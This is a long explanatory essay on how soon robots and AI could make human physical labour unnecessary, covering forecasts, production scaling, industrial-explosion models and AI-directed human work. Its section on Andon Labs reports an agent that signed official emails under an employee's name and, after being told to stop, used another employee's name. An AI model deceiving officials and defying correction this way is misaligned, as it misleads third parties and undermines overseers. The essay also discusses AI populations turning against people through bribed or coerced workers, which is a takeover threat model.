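The first answer depends on incentives, and Lee wasn't sure they were strong. He thought most routine work in a chip factory was probably automated already, so replacing the remaining people would save wages without making the factory much faster. Cotra replied that the larger benefit would be more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, can supply, and Collier added that efforts to build chip plants in the United States repeatedly face a shortage of trained staff. Lee agreed that new factories would be profitable, but he suspected that the hard part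 of building them was transferring the same tacit knowledge out of Taiwan.

Both accounts could be right for different parts of the supply chain. Chip factories are valuable enough that someone will pay to record what their technicians know. Collier pointed out that the incentive may be weaker for the thousands of component suppliers further upstream, which self-sufficient AI would also need. AI systems learning by trial and error would also have to master each missing skill before the equipment that depended on it wore out.

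### The last 1% of tasks

Lee expects automation to stall just short of completion. A robot bolted to a factory floor is cheaper, sturdier and easier to repair than a humanoid, and may do 90% of a job if somebody puts the box of parts next to it. Its owner will usually hire someone to carry the box, and expand that whole system, before paying for a machine that can also carry it. In a summary report on humanoids, the UK government also questions whether they would offer substantially better value than other kinds of automation.

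The leftover tasks are also scattered across many places. Somebody has to climb the telephone pole, thread fibre through the crawl space, or be at the mine in Chile when a machine jams. Brooks gives the example of food delivery robots, where each delivery involves at least three people: one to load the robot, the customer who unloads it, and a remote operator who can take over if there is a problem.

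Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these remaining tasks at around the same time. She argues that software went through a similar change. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, with specialised methods. Then models trained on a very broad range of text became able to code, converse and write essays, all at around the same time. She expects mining, construction and robot maintenance to be automated together in the same way.

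The difficulty with her comparison is that getting from mostly right to almost always right has been slow and hard to forecast in physical work. Lee recalled that ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, and that nobody could tell how long 99.99% would take. This is partly because failures become rarer as a system improves. A robot that fails once in 50 picks produces 100 failures in 5,000 picks, but one that fails once in 5,000 needs 500,000 picks to produce as many. A large fleet can make that many picks quickly, which is one reason to expect faster progress in warehouses than in crawl spaces.

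### What would change their minds

Collier asked each of them what they would look for over the next two or three years. Cotra wanted to see a graph of how fast robot hands are improving and to know whether $100 million would buy a great one today. She would also watch general-purpose robot models, and would push her predicted date back if they stagnated. She also wanted someone to map every step of AI production and count the people it still needs. If that number did not fall, she would conclude that progress was slower.

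Lee would watch how many humanoid robots there are, what they can do, and especially how much they cost and how easy they are to repair. If their numbers rose rapidly, that would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots were unimpressive, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs for clumsy robot hands. If robotics progressed rapidly but there were still few humanoids, that would suggest people were keeping an essential role.

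Some of this evidence is now available. Figure's test in 30 unfamiliar homes suggests that general-purpose models are not stagnating. Lee's headcount has turned out to be a poor signal on its own, because production rose tenfold in 2025 while real-world use rose by just 10%, according to Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026). Controls, Drives & Automation reports that academic research and entertainment still dominate their use. Thousands of robots in laboratories and dance shows are weak evidence of whether a factory can do without people, so the number in paid, unsupervised work would be a better test for both of them.

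### Forecasts that answer a different question

Many of the dates in public discussion leave out physical work. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) asked when most members of its expert panel would agree that AGI exists. Its definition requires an AI system to beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happened, a median year of 2050. This is still in tension with Cotra's forecast, in which research is automated well before 2050 and then leads to capable robots, and to a lesser degree with Lee's view that the minds may be ready within ten years.

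The panel's experts also disagree widely, which the median doesn't show. According to Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, differences between experts account for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half.

Other questions set a much lower bar. On Metaculus, 112 forecasters gave a 74% chance that a commercially available, general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video will cost less than $20,000 before 2030. Unitree already sells its G1 for $13,500, according to Fortune, and Skild AI claims to have a model that learns from video. A robot could meet both conditions and still fail often at simple physical tasks.

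### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts about robots have more often been too early than too late. Moravec expected general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010. Stone, Brooks and colleagues wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) that new research on manipulation would eventually be useful in homes, "perhaps around 2025". That was close for the research but too early for products. According to The Robot Report (2026), companies had struggled to get any robots except vacuum cleaners into homes. 1X Technologies opened orders for its household humanoid, NEO, in late 2025 and expected to ship the first units in 2026.

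For another forecast, researchers from Oxford and Ochanomizu University asked 65 AI experts, 29 in the United Kingdom and 36 in Japan, about 17 kinds of housework and care, according to CORDIS's *Tired of cooking, cleaning and other household chores?*. On average, the experts expected about 39% of the time people spend on these tasks to be automated by 2033. The World Economic Forum's *Domestic chores could be done by robots 40% of the time* (2023) reports that they expected more than a quarter to be automated within five years, or by about 2028, a deadline that has not yet passed. Robots that finish half their chores in a company's test are still far from doing a quarter of the housework in ordinary homes.

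Brooks has kept the most careful public record. In 2018 he published dated predictions, mostly in the form "no earlier than", and he has scored them every year since. In mid-2026 he judged that robots that physically help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would not arrive before 2028, as he had predicted. Nobody had shown a robot doing even one of these tasks dependably. He reached the same verdict on robots that carry a parcel from the van to just inside the front door. He also thought his product dates of 2030 and 2035 for a robot that can get around almost any American home might be too early, because the "homes" in demonstrations were film sets with wide, clear walkways. Figure ran its test in rented homes a couple of months later, which answers part of this complaint.

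Brooks's record is less impressive than it looks, though. A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date, so it counts as correct whether the robot arrives a year after that date or never. His record also depends on how terms are defined. Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Many of Waymo's passengers would say they already use one. Brooks disagrees, because remote staff can still intervene and his own ride ended somewhere other than his house.

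The clearest recent case of forecasters underestimating the speed of progress is in software. In April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task, measured in human working time, that the best AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The figure was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a model that managed 3.1 hours. A handful of cases can't establish a rule, but they fit the idea that machines will match people's judgement before they match people's physical abilities.

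Benjie Holson's forecast is a partial exception, because it concerns robots in homes. He used to think they were at least fifteen years away, but has since cut his estimate to at least six. Like Brooks's dates, this is a lower bound, so it is compatible with both Cotra's ten years and Lee's fifty.

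## How fast could capable robots be built and put to work?

Even robots that could do any manual job would change little until factories had built millions of them. Manufacturers shipped close to 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, compared with about 18,500 in all of 2025, according to the market research firm IDC (cited in Sellers, 2026, *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*).

Other firms counted fewer. Counterpoint Research counted just over 22,000 for the same six months, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot*. Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. The firms also disagree about individual manufacturers. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* lists more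 than 7,000 robots for the Chinese company Unitree, while Smart Analytics Global counted about 5,900. For 2025, IDC ranked Unitree's rival AgiBot first with about 5,200, but Unitree said it had shipped more than 5,500, as CGTN (2026) reported.

Estimates differ more on what the robots are used for. IDC estimates that about 70% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to research labs, schools, exhibitions and government data-collection centres. About 30% went into real-world work, up from 16% in 2025. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026), which gives the same total as Smart Analytics Global, puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%. The word "commercial" may explain much of this difference, since it could include robots hired to perform at trade fairs. IDC (2026) had earlier found that performances, education,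 data collection and guided tours made up more than 85% of deployments in 2025. IDC's categories are the better guide to physical work, and they imply that only about 7,500 of the robots shipped in those six months were put to such work.

Announced industrial plans are small next to these totals. The British company Humanoid expects to place 1,000–2,000 robots in the factories of Schaeffler, a German industrial supplier, by 2032, according to Reuters' *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants*. It will start with two German sites between December 2026 and June 2027. The logistics company GXO intends to use up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots over four years, but only if trials that begin in 2027 meet agreed targets, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Together, the two plans cover at most 3,000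 robots, or about three weeks of humanoid shipments at IDC's first-half rate.

Humanoid's orders for parts suggest that it hopes to build more robots. Schaeffler also agreed to supply it with actuators, the parts that move a robot's joints. Humanoid's chief executive, Artem Sokolov, told Reuters that the agreement should cover at least a million actuators over five years. If each robot needed 20 to 40, a million would be enough for 25,000 to 50,000 robots.

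### How quickly factories could respond

Suppose robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, and demand for them was almost unlimited. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, estimated how fast production could then grow. They began with current trends:

| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Yearly output doubles every |
|---|---|---|
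| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The average doubling time is about three years, or just under two years without robotic arms. The six-month doubling time for humanoids is the least reliable figure in the table, because it is much easier to go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far want humanoids for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière put more trust in the trend for quadrupeds, which customers already use for inspection and security.

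Wartime production gives some indication of how a jump in demand might affect robot output. American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the wartime cases judged most comparable, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. Output of quadruped robots now grows about 2.3-fold a year, so the same boost would raise that to between 3.2-fold and 5-fold, doubling output roughly every five to eight months. Output of drones, robot arms and wheeled robots would double every 10 to 16 months.

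Robot production may grow faster or slower than wartime production did. Robots that could replace manual workers would be worth far more to buyers than artillery shells, but a wartime government can order a car factory to make tanks. Even in wartime, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

Manufacturers would also have to build factories. A new plant takes 6 to 9 months in China at best and two years or more in most Western countries, although an American company can convert an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months. Denain and Rivière estimate that producing 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 workers, which is a small workforce for an industry of this size.

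The scarcest parts are precision reducers, which convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. A fairly simple humanoid needs six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, so the supply of either type would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought any. Elon Musk's target for Tesla's Optimus is 20,000 robots a week, or about a million a year, which is twice this limit. He says reaching that rate will take at least a year. Robots with very dexterous hands might each need three times as many reducers.

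The limit can rise, because making reducers takes much less precision than making computer chips and doesn't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold after a jump in demand. If that jump came at the end of 2027, they think production of 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things went unusually well.

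### From 50,000 robots to 100 million

The doubling time matters much more than the disagreements about today's shipments. Suppose manufacturers make 50,000 humanoids in 2026, which is twice IDC's first-half figure and a little below the roughly 60,000 that Smart Analytics Global expects. If yearly output doubles every *T* years, it grows by a factor of *q* = 2^(1/*T*) each year, and cumulative production from the start of 2026 through *n* more years after 2026 is 50,000 × (1 + *q* + *q*² + … + *qⁿ*).

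| Yearly output doubles every | Total production passes 100 million in |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 2032 |
| 1 year | 2036 |
| 2 years | 2045 |
| 3 years | 2053 |

If the true figure for 2026 were only 25,000, each date would be about one doubling time later, which is a year in the second row and three years in the last.

Market forecasts are closer to the faster rows. IDC now expects more than 750,000 shipments in 2030, up from the 510,000 it forecast in April. Reaching the new figure from a base of 50,000 would take one doubling a year. The research firm Omdia forecasts about 2.6 million a year by 2035, or one doubling every 19 months, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026). Another research firm, TrendForce, expected Chinese output to grow by 94% in 2026, according to I-Connect007's *China's Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in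 2026*, but that forecast already looks too low.

These dates assume that no robots are scrapped. If every robot lasted exactly three years, nearly 90% of those built by 2036 would still be working in the one-year case, because most would be new. In the three-year case, only half of those built by 2053 would still be working. Durability therefore matters more when production grows slowly.

### When AI can already run the robots

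Denain and Rivière assumed that people would still manage and staff the factories, and mostly left out robots building robots. Two other estimates include it, by assuming that AI can already control machines as well as people can.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research organisation calls a rough research note, estimates how quickly the stock of factories could double by comparing what factories make in a year with what they are worth. If $1 billion of factories can produce $1 billion of new factories and machines a year, the stock can double in a year. American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which gives a doubling time of about two years. (Forethought prints both amounts in billions but must mean trillions, since US Bureau of Economic Analysis data put all private equipment and structures in the country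 at about $27 trillion. The ratio is the same either way.) Forethought guesses that AI management would make this capital two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

As a check, Forethought asks how soon a humanoid could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive as the average person would do $240,000 of work a year, repaying a price of $100,000 in five months. But doubling the number of robots that fast would require building new factories in weeks instead of a year or two, which would cost much more. After adjusting for this and for cheaper AI labour, Forethought again gets about a year. It gives a looser estimate for the real world of "a few years, rather than months or decades".

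The comparison with manufacturing leaves out the power stations, mines and construction firms that factories depend on. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, includes them. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, explains the method. Let *x* be the list of every sector's yearly output. If people consume nothing and the economy reinvests everything it makes, then

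*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

where *Ax* is what the sectors use up in production, such as the steel in cars, and *Dx* replaces whatever wears out. *B* is the stock of machines and buildings needed for each dollar of yearly output, so *gBx* is the new capital needed to grow at rate *g*. The largest possible *g* is the fastest rate at which the whole system can copy itself.

A single sector with invented numbers shows how this works. Say each dollar of output uses up 50 cents of materials and 5 cents of replacements, and requires 75 cents' worth of machinery. The remaining 45 cents buys new machinery, so the economy grows at a rate of 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 0.6 a year and doubles in about 14 months. With the real tables and free labour, Binder gets 0.61. He then adds costs one at a time, which gives these doubling times:

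| Costs included so far | Plants run as they do today | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Human consumption | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Binder's main estimate is a doubling time of roughly a year, or well under two years with construction delays, and it assumes that nearly all output goes into growth. With ordinary consumption and today's working hours, his model gives three years, the same as Epoch's average for present-day robots. He expects the companies and countries that own the machines to reinvest most of their output to keep up with their rivals. Even if they reinvested only half, he calculates that the doubling time would be 20 months.

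Growth would also start slowly, because today's economy makes too few machines and too little metal to expand that fast. In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, energy output takes about four years to double, then about two years to double again. Robot numbers grow sooner, passing 20 million around the fourth year if plants run day and night. Doubling every year from 50,000 in 2026 would give only about 1.6 million robots by 2030. Binder's figure is much higher because he assumes the whole economy can redirect its investment towards robots and automated factories.

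Binder's analyses begin at the point when AI can do all the work, and he doesn't estimate when that will be. Someone who reposted Fin Moorhouse's interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Binder largely accepts this. He writes that people who forecast slow growth are implicitly forecasting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

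### Repairs and leftover tasks

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections to very fast growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. It concludes that most of them probably wouldn't prevent such growth, but that nobody should be highly confident.

If robots wore out fast enough, the work of repairing and replacing them could keep their numbers from growing. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) divides the rate at which robots produce new robots by the rate at which they retire. In the simplest case, this ratio is the number of robots that one robot helps to build in its working life. If the ratio is below one, the robot population shrinks, however good the software is.

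Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks if it works around the clock in place of someone who costs $30 an hour. A robot that wore out sooner would never repay its price, which supports Lee's objection about durability. The six-week figure also depends on the robot working as fast as a person. Today's robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower, so they would need about 4 to 14 months.

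Binder replies that robots are a small part of what a growing economy has to build. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, his estimate of the doubling time at today's working hours rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years. Robots that lasted a tenth as long should slow growth no more than that.

Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* also argues that cheaper equipment that wears out sooner is better suited to a fast-growing economy. If the economy doubles every year, a machine that lasts 30 years is a negligible part of the capital stock for most of its life. Binder calculates that redesigning production in this and other ways would cut the doubling time to four to eight months. However, his upper limits on how far each kind of equipment could change are estimates by the AI model Claude and aren't based on measurements.

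Tasks that machines can't do may be a bigger obstacle. The economists Jones and Tonetti model production as a chain with weak links. In their model every task is essential, so even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite. Binder replies that automation frees people to do whatever is left. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and he expects AI to have learnt the remaining tasks by then. If production doubled every year, AI would have a little over four years to learn them.

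This works if the freed workers can do the leftover tasks. Many could probably carry boxes or thread cable, perhaps with an AI system directing them. But they could not quickly replace the chip technicians whose knowledge nobody has written down. When Binder posted Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* online, a reader suggested that advanced chips were the most likely bottleneck because they are complex and take a long time to make. Binder was sceptical because chips make up a small share of the capital required in his model, but he said he had not investigated this in detail.

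His reply is also compatible with people remaining indispensable while the economy grows explosively. If people were needed for only 1% of the work, as in Lee's account of the last tasks to be automated, production could grow 100-fold before a shortage of workers limited it. Fast growth in the number of robots would therefore not by itself show that people were no longer needed.

Capable robots could take much longer to arrive if physical work is far harder to automate than cognitive work. In a numerical example in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), AI can do the cognitive task after about 11.5 years and the physical one after about 92. The example assumes the physical task needs 10 million times as much computing power, and the supply of computing power grows by about 22% a year. If the supply doubled every year instead, the 92 years would fall to about 27. The long delay is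 therefore mostly a result of the chosen numbers, and is weak evidence about when real robots will be ready.

### Permits and slow adoption

Construction delays slow growth because a half-finished factory ties up materials and produces nothing. With plants running day and night, the economy in Binder's model doubles in about 11 months if there are no delays. If buildings come into use two years late and equipment six months late, it takes 18 months. This gives some support to the claim in Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a summary of Binder's interview, that the economy would double roughly every year "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation".

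The model accounts for late permits, but not for governments that refuse permits or cap the number of robots. Binder's fastest estimates also assume that regulators cause no delay. He accepts that regulation would slow deployment, but doubts that every country would keep restricting it.

Customers may also be slow to adopt robots. Sellers reports that Agility charges companies about $500,000 to try its Digit humanoid in their own operations. The research firm Gartner predicts that fewer than 20 companies will put humanoids into production use in manufacturing or supply chains through 2028. Binder thinks slow adoption would at worst delay the explosion, and that a delay of a few years hardly matters when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He expects capable AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains, and points out that people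 took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet.

That comparison fits software better than robots, because using a chatbot doesn't require rearranging a factory. Robots that could learn a job the way a new employee does would need fewer expensive trials, which supports Binder's view. His reply is strongest if adoption starts late and then proceeds at full speed. If each new use still needed its own safety and productivity tests, as GXO plans, the tests would slow every doubling. Increasing the doubling time from one year to two would delay the hundred-millionth humanoid from 2036 to 2045.

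## Does it matter whether capability or deployment comes first?

Employers need people for a physical job until software can do it unaided and factories have built enough machines to run that software. The later of these two developments determines when people become dispensable. Their order also matters because it affects how long AI systems that plan better than people will still depend on human physical labor, and how much warning people get before that dependence ends.

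### Capable software, few robots

Forethought expects the software to come first, partly because cognitive tasks are less varied than physical ones and involve fewer real-world complications. It expects that even with a perfect humanoid design, building millions of robots would take years. Lee told Asterisk that getting from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots would take 10 to 20 years.

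During those years people would keep the leverage that comes from others needing their work, taxes or military service. An AI system might plan a power station better than any engineer, but people would still have to pour the concrete and could refuse to do it.

Forethought expects firms to respond with AI-directed human labour, in which people do the physical work while an AI system plans it and instructs them. Workers might carry phones whose cameras and microphones let the system follow their work and advise each of them in real time. The system could also use this data to reorganise whole factories, and could adjust a large project's plan as hundreds of people progressed at different speeds. None of this requires better robots, so it could spread fairly quickly if workers and regulators accepted it.

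Forethought estimates that it could raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three gains:

- **Better workers, about 2×.** Labourers in the United States earn $13–26 an hour, and the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Good instructions might bring most people close to the best.
- **Better organisation, about 3×.** The top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm.
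- **More workers, about 2×.** People whose office work AI has taken over would move into manual jobs.

The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10 and describes as uncertain. This estimate is probably too high for today's equipment. A top firm is ahead partly because it has better workers and machines, so multiplying the first two numbers counts some of the same advantage twice. Doubling the number of people on a building site also won't double the output if they have to share one crane. If organisation added only a factor of 2 and the extra workers a factor of 1.5, the total would be 6. Instructions that let people outperform today's best workers would raise the total again. Even a sixfold gain would give firms a very strong reason to put software in charge of planning, years before they could replace the workers.

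### Who is in control when a person takes the instructions?

In teleoperation, a person decides what to do and a machine does it. AI-directed human labour reverses these roles, although the worker, unlike a robot arm, can refuse. But workers need to know what an instruction is for to judge whether to refuse it, and those who see only one step of a plan may not know. The owner of the business still sets the goals, pays the wages and can switch the software off.

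The start-up Andon Labs has been running small businesses this way to find out how AI agents fail. In San Francisco, it gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a corporate card and told it to open a shop and make a profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). Luna chose the stock, set the prices, interviewed applicants by phone and picked the staff. *On Running a Real Business*, a statement in the agent's name, says that no human approved its stock orders or its changes to the staff schedule in advance. According to Fortune (2026), co-founder Lukas Petersson describes such businesses as having zero human "decision-makers", but they still need people for physical tasks.

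Luna's staff have not found it strict, and one called it "a damn near non-entity", according to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026). In its first four months, Luna approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that left nobody to open the shop. It also posted an employee's salary in a public channel and lost $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. One worker said they have to direct Luna more than they would direct a boss in a normal situation.

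In August 2026 the agent Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna's handbook called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, but The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reported that Luna had lost track of the handbook. Luna recommended the dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

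Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, where an agent named Mona manages human baristas, had similar trouble with memory. According to James Brooks's Associated Press report *The barista is human* (2026), Mona ordered 6,000 napkins for the tiny café and sometimes missed the bakeries' daily deadlines, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. A member of Andon Labs' staff blamed the agent's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. When earlier orders drop out of that window, the agent acts as if it had never placed them. Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but the staff pointed out that they would probably explode, according to Andon Labs' own account, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

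In a more serious failure, Mona signed emails to the alcohol licensing department with an Andon Labs employee's name, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. After the company told it to stop, it used another employee's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

In these businesses the software makes most of the daily decisions, while people keep the powers that would matter in a serious dispute. Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers, guarantees their pay and monitors the agents' messages. An ordinary employer need not do any of this. Even here, the staff could do very little without the agent. When two doctors tried to buy two mugs in June, Luna was offline and nobody had authorised the employee in the shop to take any payment. The purchase took about two weeks of emails.

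Human review may also weaken once people treat the software as a colleague. In an experiment by Emma Wiles, managers checked drafts labelled as the work of either an AI employee or an AI tool. In organisations that already had AI on the organisation chart, managers caught 16% fewer errors in the "employee's" drafts and held themselves less accountable for the result. In other organisations, the label made little difference.

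Online marketplaces can connect AI agents to workers without an employer. RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets agents post tasks for people to do. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 posts from the site's first two weeks. About a third came through channels meant for software, though a person may have been behind some of these. Only 14 of the 303 posts required someone to be at a particular place, and requesters had filled fewer than 3% of the openings. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter describes working for two days without earning anything. The site is therefore poor evidence that AI agents can organise physical work.

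It is better evidence about what workers can find out. The site labelled 300 of the 303 requesters "human", including all those that had used a software channel. Some of the posts sought help with fraud. Workers who can't tell who is instructing them, or why, can still refuse, but they have little information to base that decision on.

### How many people does AI still need?

Cotra suggested a weaker milestone than self-sufficient AI, based on how many people are needed to sustain a given population of AI systems. She and Lee discussed her guess that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people, including those who run the mines, power stations and chip factories. She thinks the danger changes when the number falls to thousands or hundreds. Tens of millions of people could hardly all be bribed or frightened into maintaining an AI population that had turned against everyone else,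 but a few thousand might be, and some might volunteer.

Cotra also asks whether these people would need expertise or could follow instructions. This affects their leverage as much as their number does. If only 10,000 technicians can repair a certain machine, they can stop production by refusing to work. But if an AI system can talk any careful person through the repair, it can replace the technicians with any of billions of people. AI-directed human labour could therefore weaken individual workers long before robots replace them, even though the AI systems would still depend on people as a group.

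Cotra imagines millions of robots doing nearly everything, with only thousands of people doing the remaining tasks, like a worker who still moves items in an almost fully automated factory. Lee doubts that so few people would be enough, because the remaining tasks, such as mining and line repair, are spread across so many places. He was unsure whether the total would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions of people.

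The number of people needed to keep AI running depends heavily on how many separate sites its supply chain has. Suppose, as an invented example, that it has 50,000 mines, power stations, substations, ports and factories, and that each needs just one person on site at all times. Covering every hour of the week takes about four people working ordinary hours, so the supply chain would need about 200,000 people, even if robots did 99% of the work at every site. To need fewer than 10,000 people, the AI population would have to manage with fewer than 2,500 such sites, or let one crew travel between many of them and accept long stoppages. Cotra's self-sufficient AI could run at a fraction of today's output, so it might need far fewer sites. The disagreement is therefore partly about how small a working supply chain can be.

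Lee does accept that AI could direct people long before it could do without them. He thinks an AI model could make all of a society's high-level decisions, and people with cameras and earpieces could carry those decisions out, a decade or more before robots could do everything people can at a reasonable cost. He guesses this would take tens of millions of workers, and he hopes they wouldn't put up with it.

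### Many robots waiting for better software

If robots spread first, factories will already have built the machines by the time the software can run them alone. Suppose a company has 100,000 identical robot arms and one operator for every 20, the ratio Plus One Robotics' crew chief reported. It needs 5,000 operators on duty. If a new version of the software cuts requests for help to a tenth, the company will need only 500. It can send that version to every arm overnight, and could take the other 4,500 operators off the schedule within days.

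An update can close the remaining gap only if that gap is in judgement and the robots have enough computing power for the new model. It can't fix a gripper that is too wide or add a missing touch sensor. A cautious company would try the update on a few machines first, and updating a fleet with several makers and owners would probably take months. The company can restore the old version if the new one fails, but only while it still has operators who know the work. After they have found other jobs, going back would mean hiring and training thousands of people.

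Deployment can come first only if robots are worth buying while people still direct them. A parcel-handling arm that needs a twentieth of one person's attention easily meets that condition. A humanoid that needs a full-time operator saves no labour, so it is worth buying mainly where the work is dangerous or a remote operator earns much less than a worker on site. Warehouse robots, road vehicles and drones are therefore more likely than home robots to be deployed in large numbers before software can replace the people directing them.

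For general-purpose robots, it may matter less than it seems whether capability or deployment comes first. If software good enough to run today's humanoids appeared, tens of thousands of those robots would already exist. Their operators would see a sudden change, but the effect on the world's supply of physical labour would be negligible.

### When both grow together

Software can also improve at the same pace as the fleet grows. Suppose the fleet of 100,000 robots and the number of robots one operator can cover both double every year. The company then needs 5,000 operators every year. After ten years it has about 100 million robots, and each operator covers about 20,000.

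Nobody has lost a job, yet the human share of the decisions has halved every year. The change is clear from the number of robots per operator but doesn't appear in employment figures. One large advantage of gradual change is that people can discover what goes wrong at 40 robots per operator before trying 80. The disadvantage is that there is no single year in which anyone has to decide whether the change should continue.

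### When the law holds capable machines back

A government could require one operator for every 20 robots even after the software no longer needed them. At $30 an hour and 20 hours a day, the operators of 100,000 robots would cost about $1.1 billion a year. For 100 million robots, they would cost about $1.1 trillion. With the larger fleet, owners would have a thousand times as much to gain from removing the rule, and firms in countries without such a rule could undercut them.

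The rule would gain defenders too. A fleet of 100 million robots would employ 5 million operators at any one time, and more across all shifts, who would have a strong interest in keeping the rule. Pressure for repeal might therefore build for many years without success. If the rule were repealed, owners could act as quickly as with a software update, because the capable software might already be installed on every machine. Lawmakers could avoid such a sudden change by raising the permitted number of robots per operator in stages.

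### How much warning would people get?

The dates below are illustrations, not forecasts. They are based on the assumption that 100 million robots are enough to do most physical work, but that number is arbitrary. The production dates are calculated from the doubling times in the previous section, which are two years if software comes first and one year in the other rows. The warning period runs from public proof that software can do the work alone to the year when people are no longer needed for most of it.

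| Ordering | Software can work alone | Robots pass 100 million | People no longer needed | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software first | 2030 | 2045 | 2045 | 15 years |
| Robots first | 2040 | 2036 | 2040 | Days or weeks |
| Both together | Job by job, 2028–2036 | 2036 | 2036 | 8 years |
| Law holds machines back | 2030 | 2036 | 2042, on repeal | 12 years |

The 15 years would give people less security than they appear to. AI systems could be directing much of the human workforce by the early 2030s, so people might give up most of the planning a decade before they stopped being needed. They would have time to bargain over the terms, but their work would already depend on the software. The 12 years under a protective law are also uncertain, because nobody would know in advance when it would be repealed.

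If robots came first, people would see the fleets growing for years, but they couldn't tell from that when the software would be ready. The developer would know sooner, from its own tests. Outsiders could get some notice if companies had to publish how often their robots needed help, provided the rate fell gradually rather than in a single release.

If the software is ready in 2030, before robots are widely deployed, slowing the doubling of robot output from every year to every two years adds nine years of warning. But if the robots are already at work when the software arrives, an update can spread just as quickly no matter how slowly factories built them.

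## Does a human supervisor still help once the machine is better?

Once a machine decides better than its supervisor, the supervisor tends to make routine decisions worse, because a person who can overrule the machine's mistakes can also overrule its correct choices. As the machine improves, the supervisor has fewer mistakes to catch and slightly more correct choices to wrongly overrule. The supervisor may still be worth keeping to prevent rare disasters or to stop a machine that pursues the wrong goal.

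### What a veto is worth

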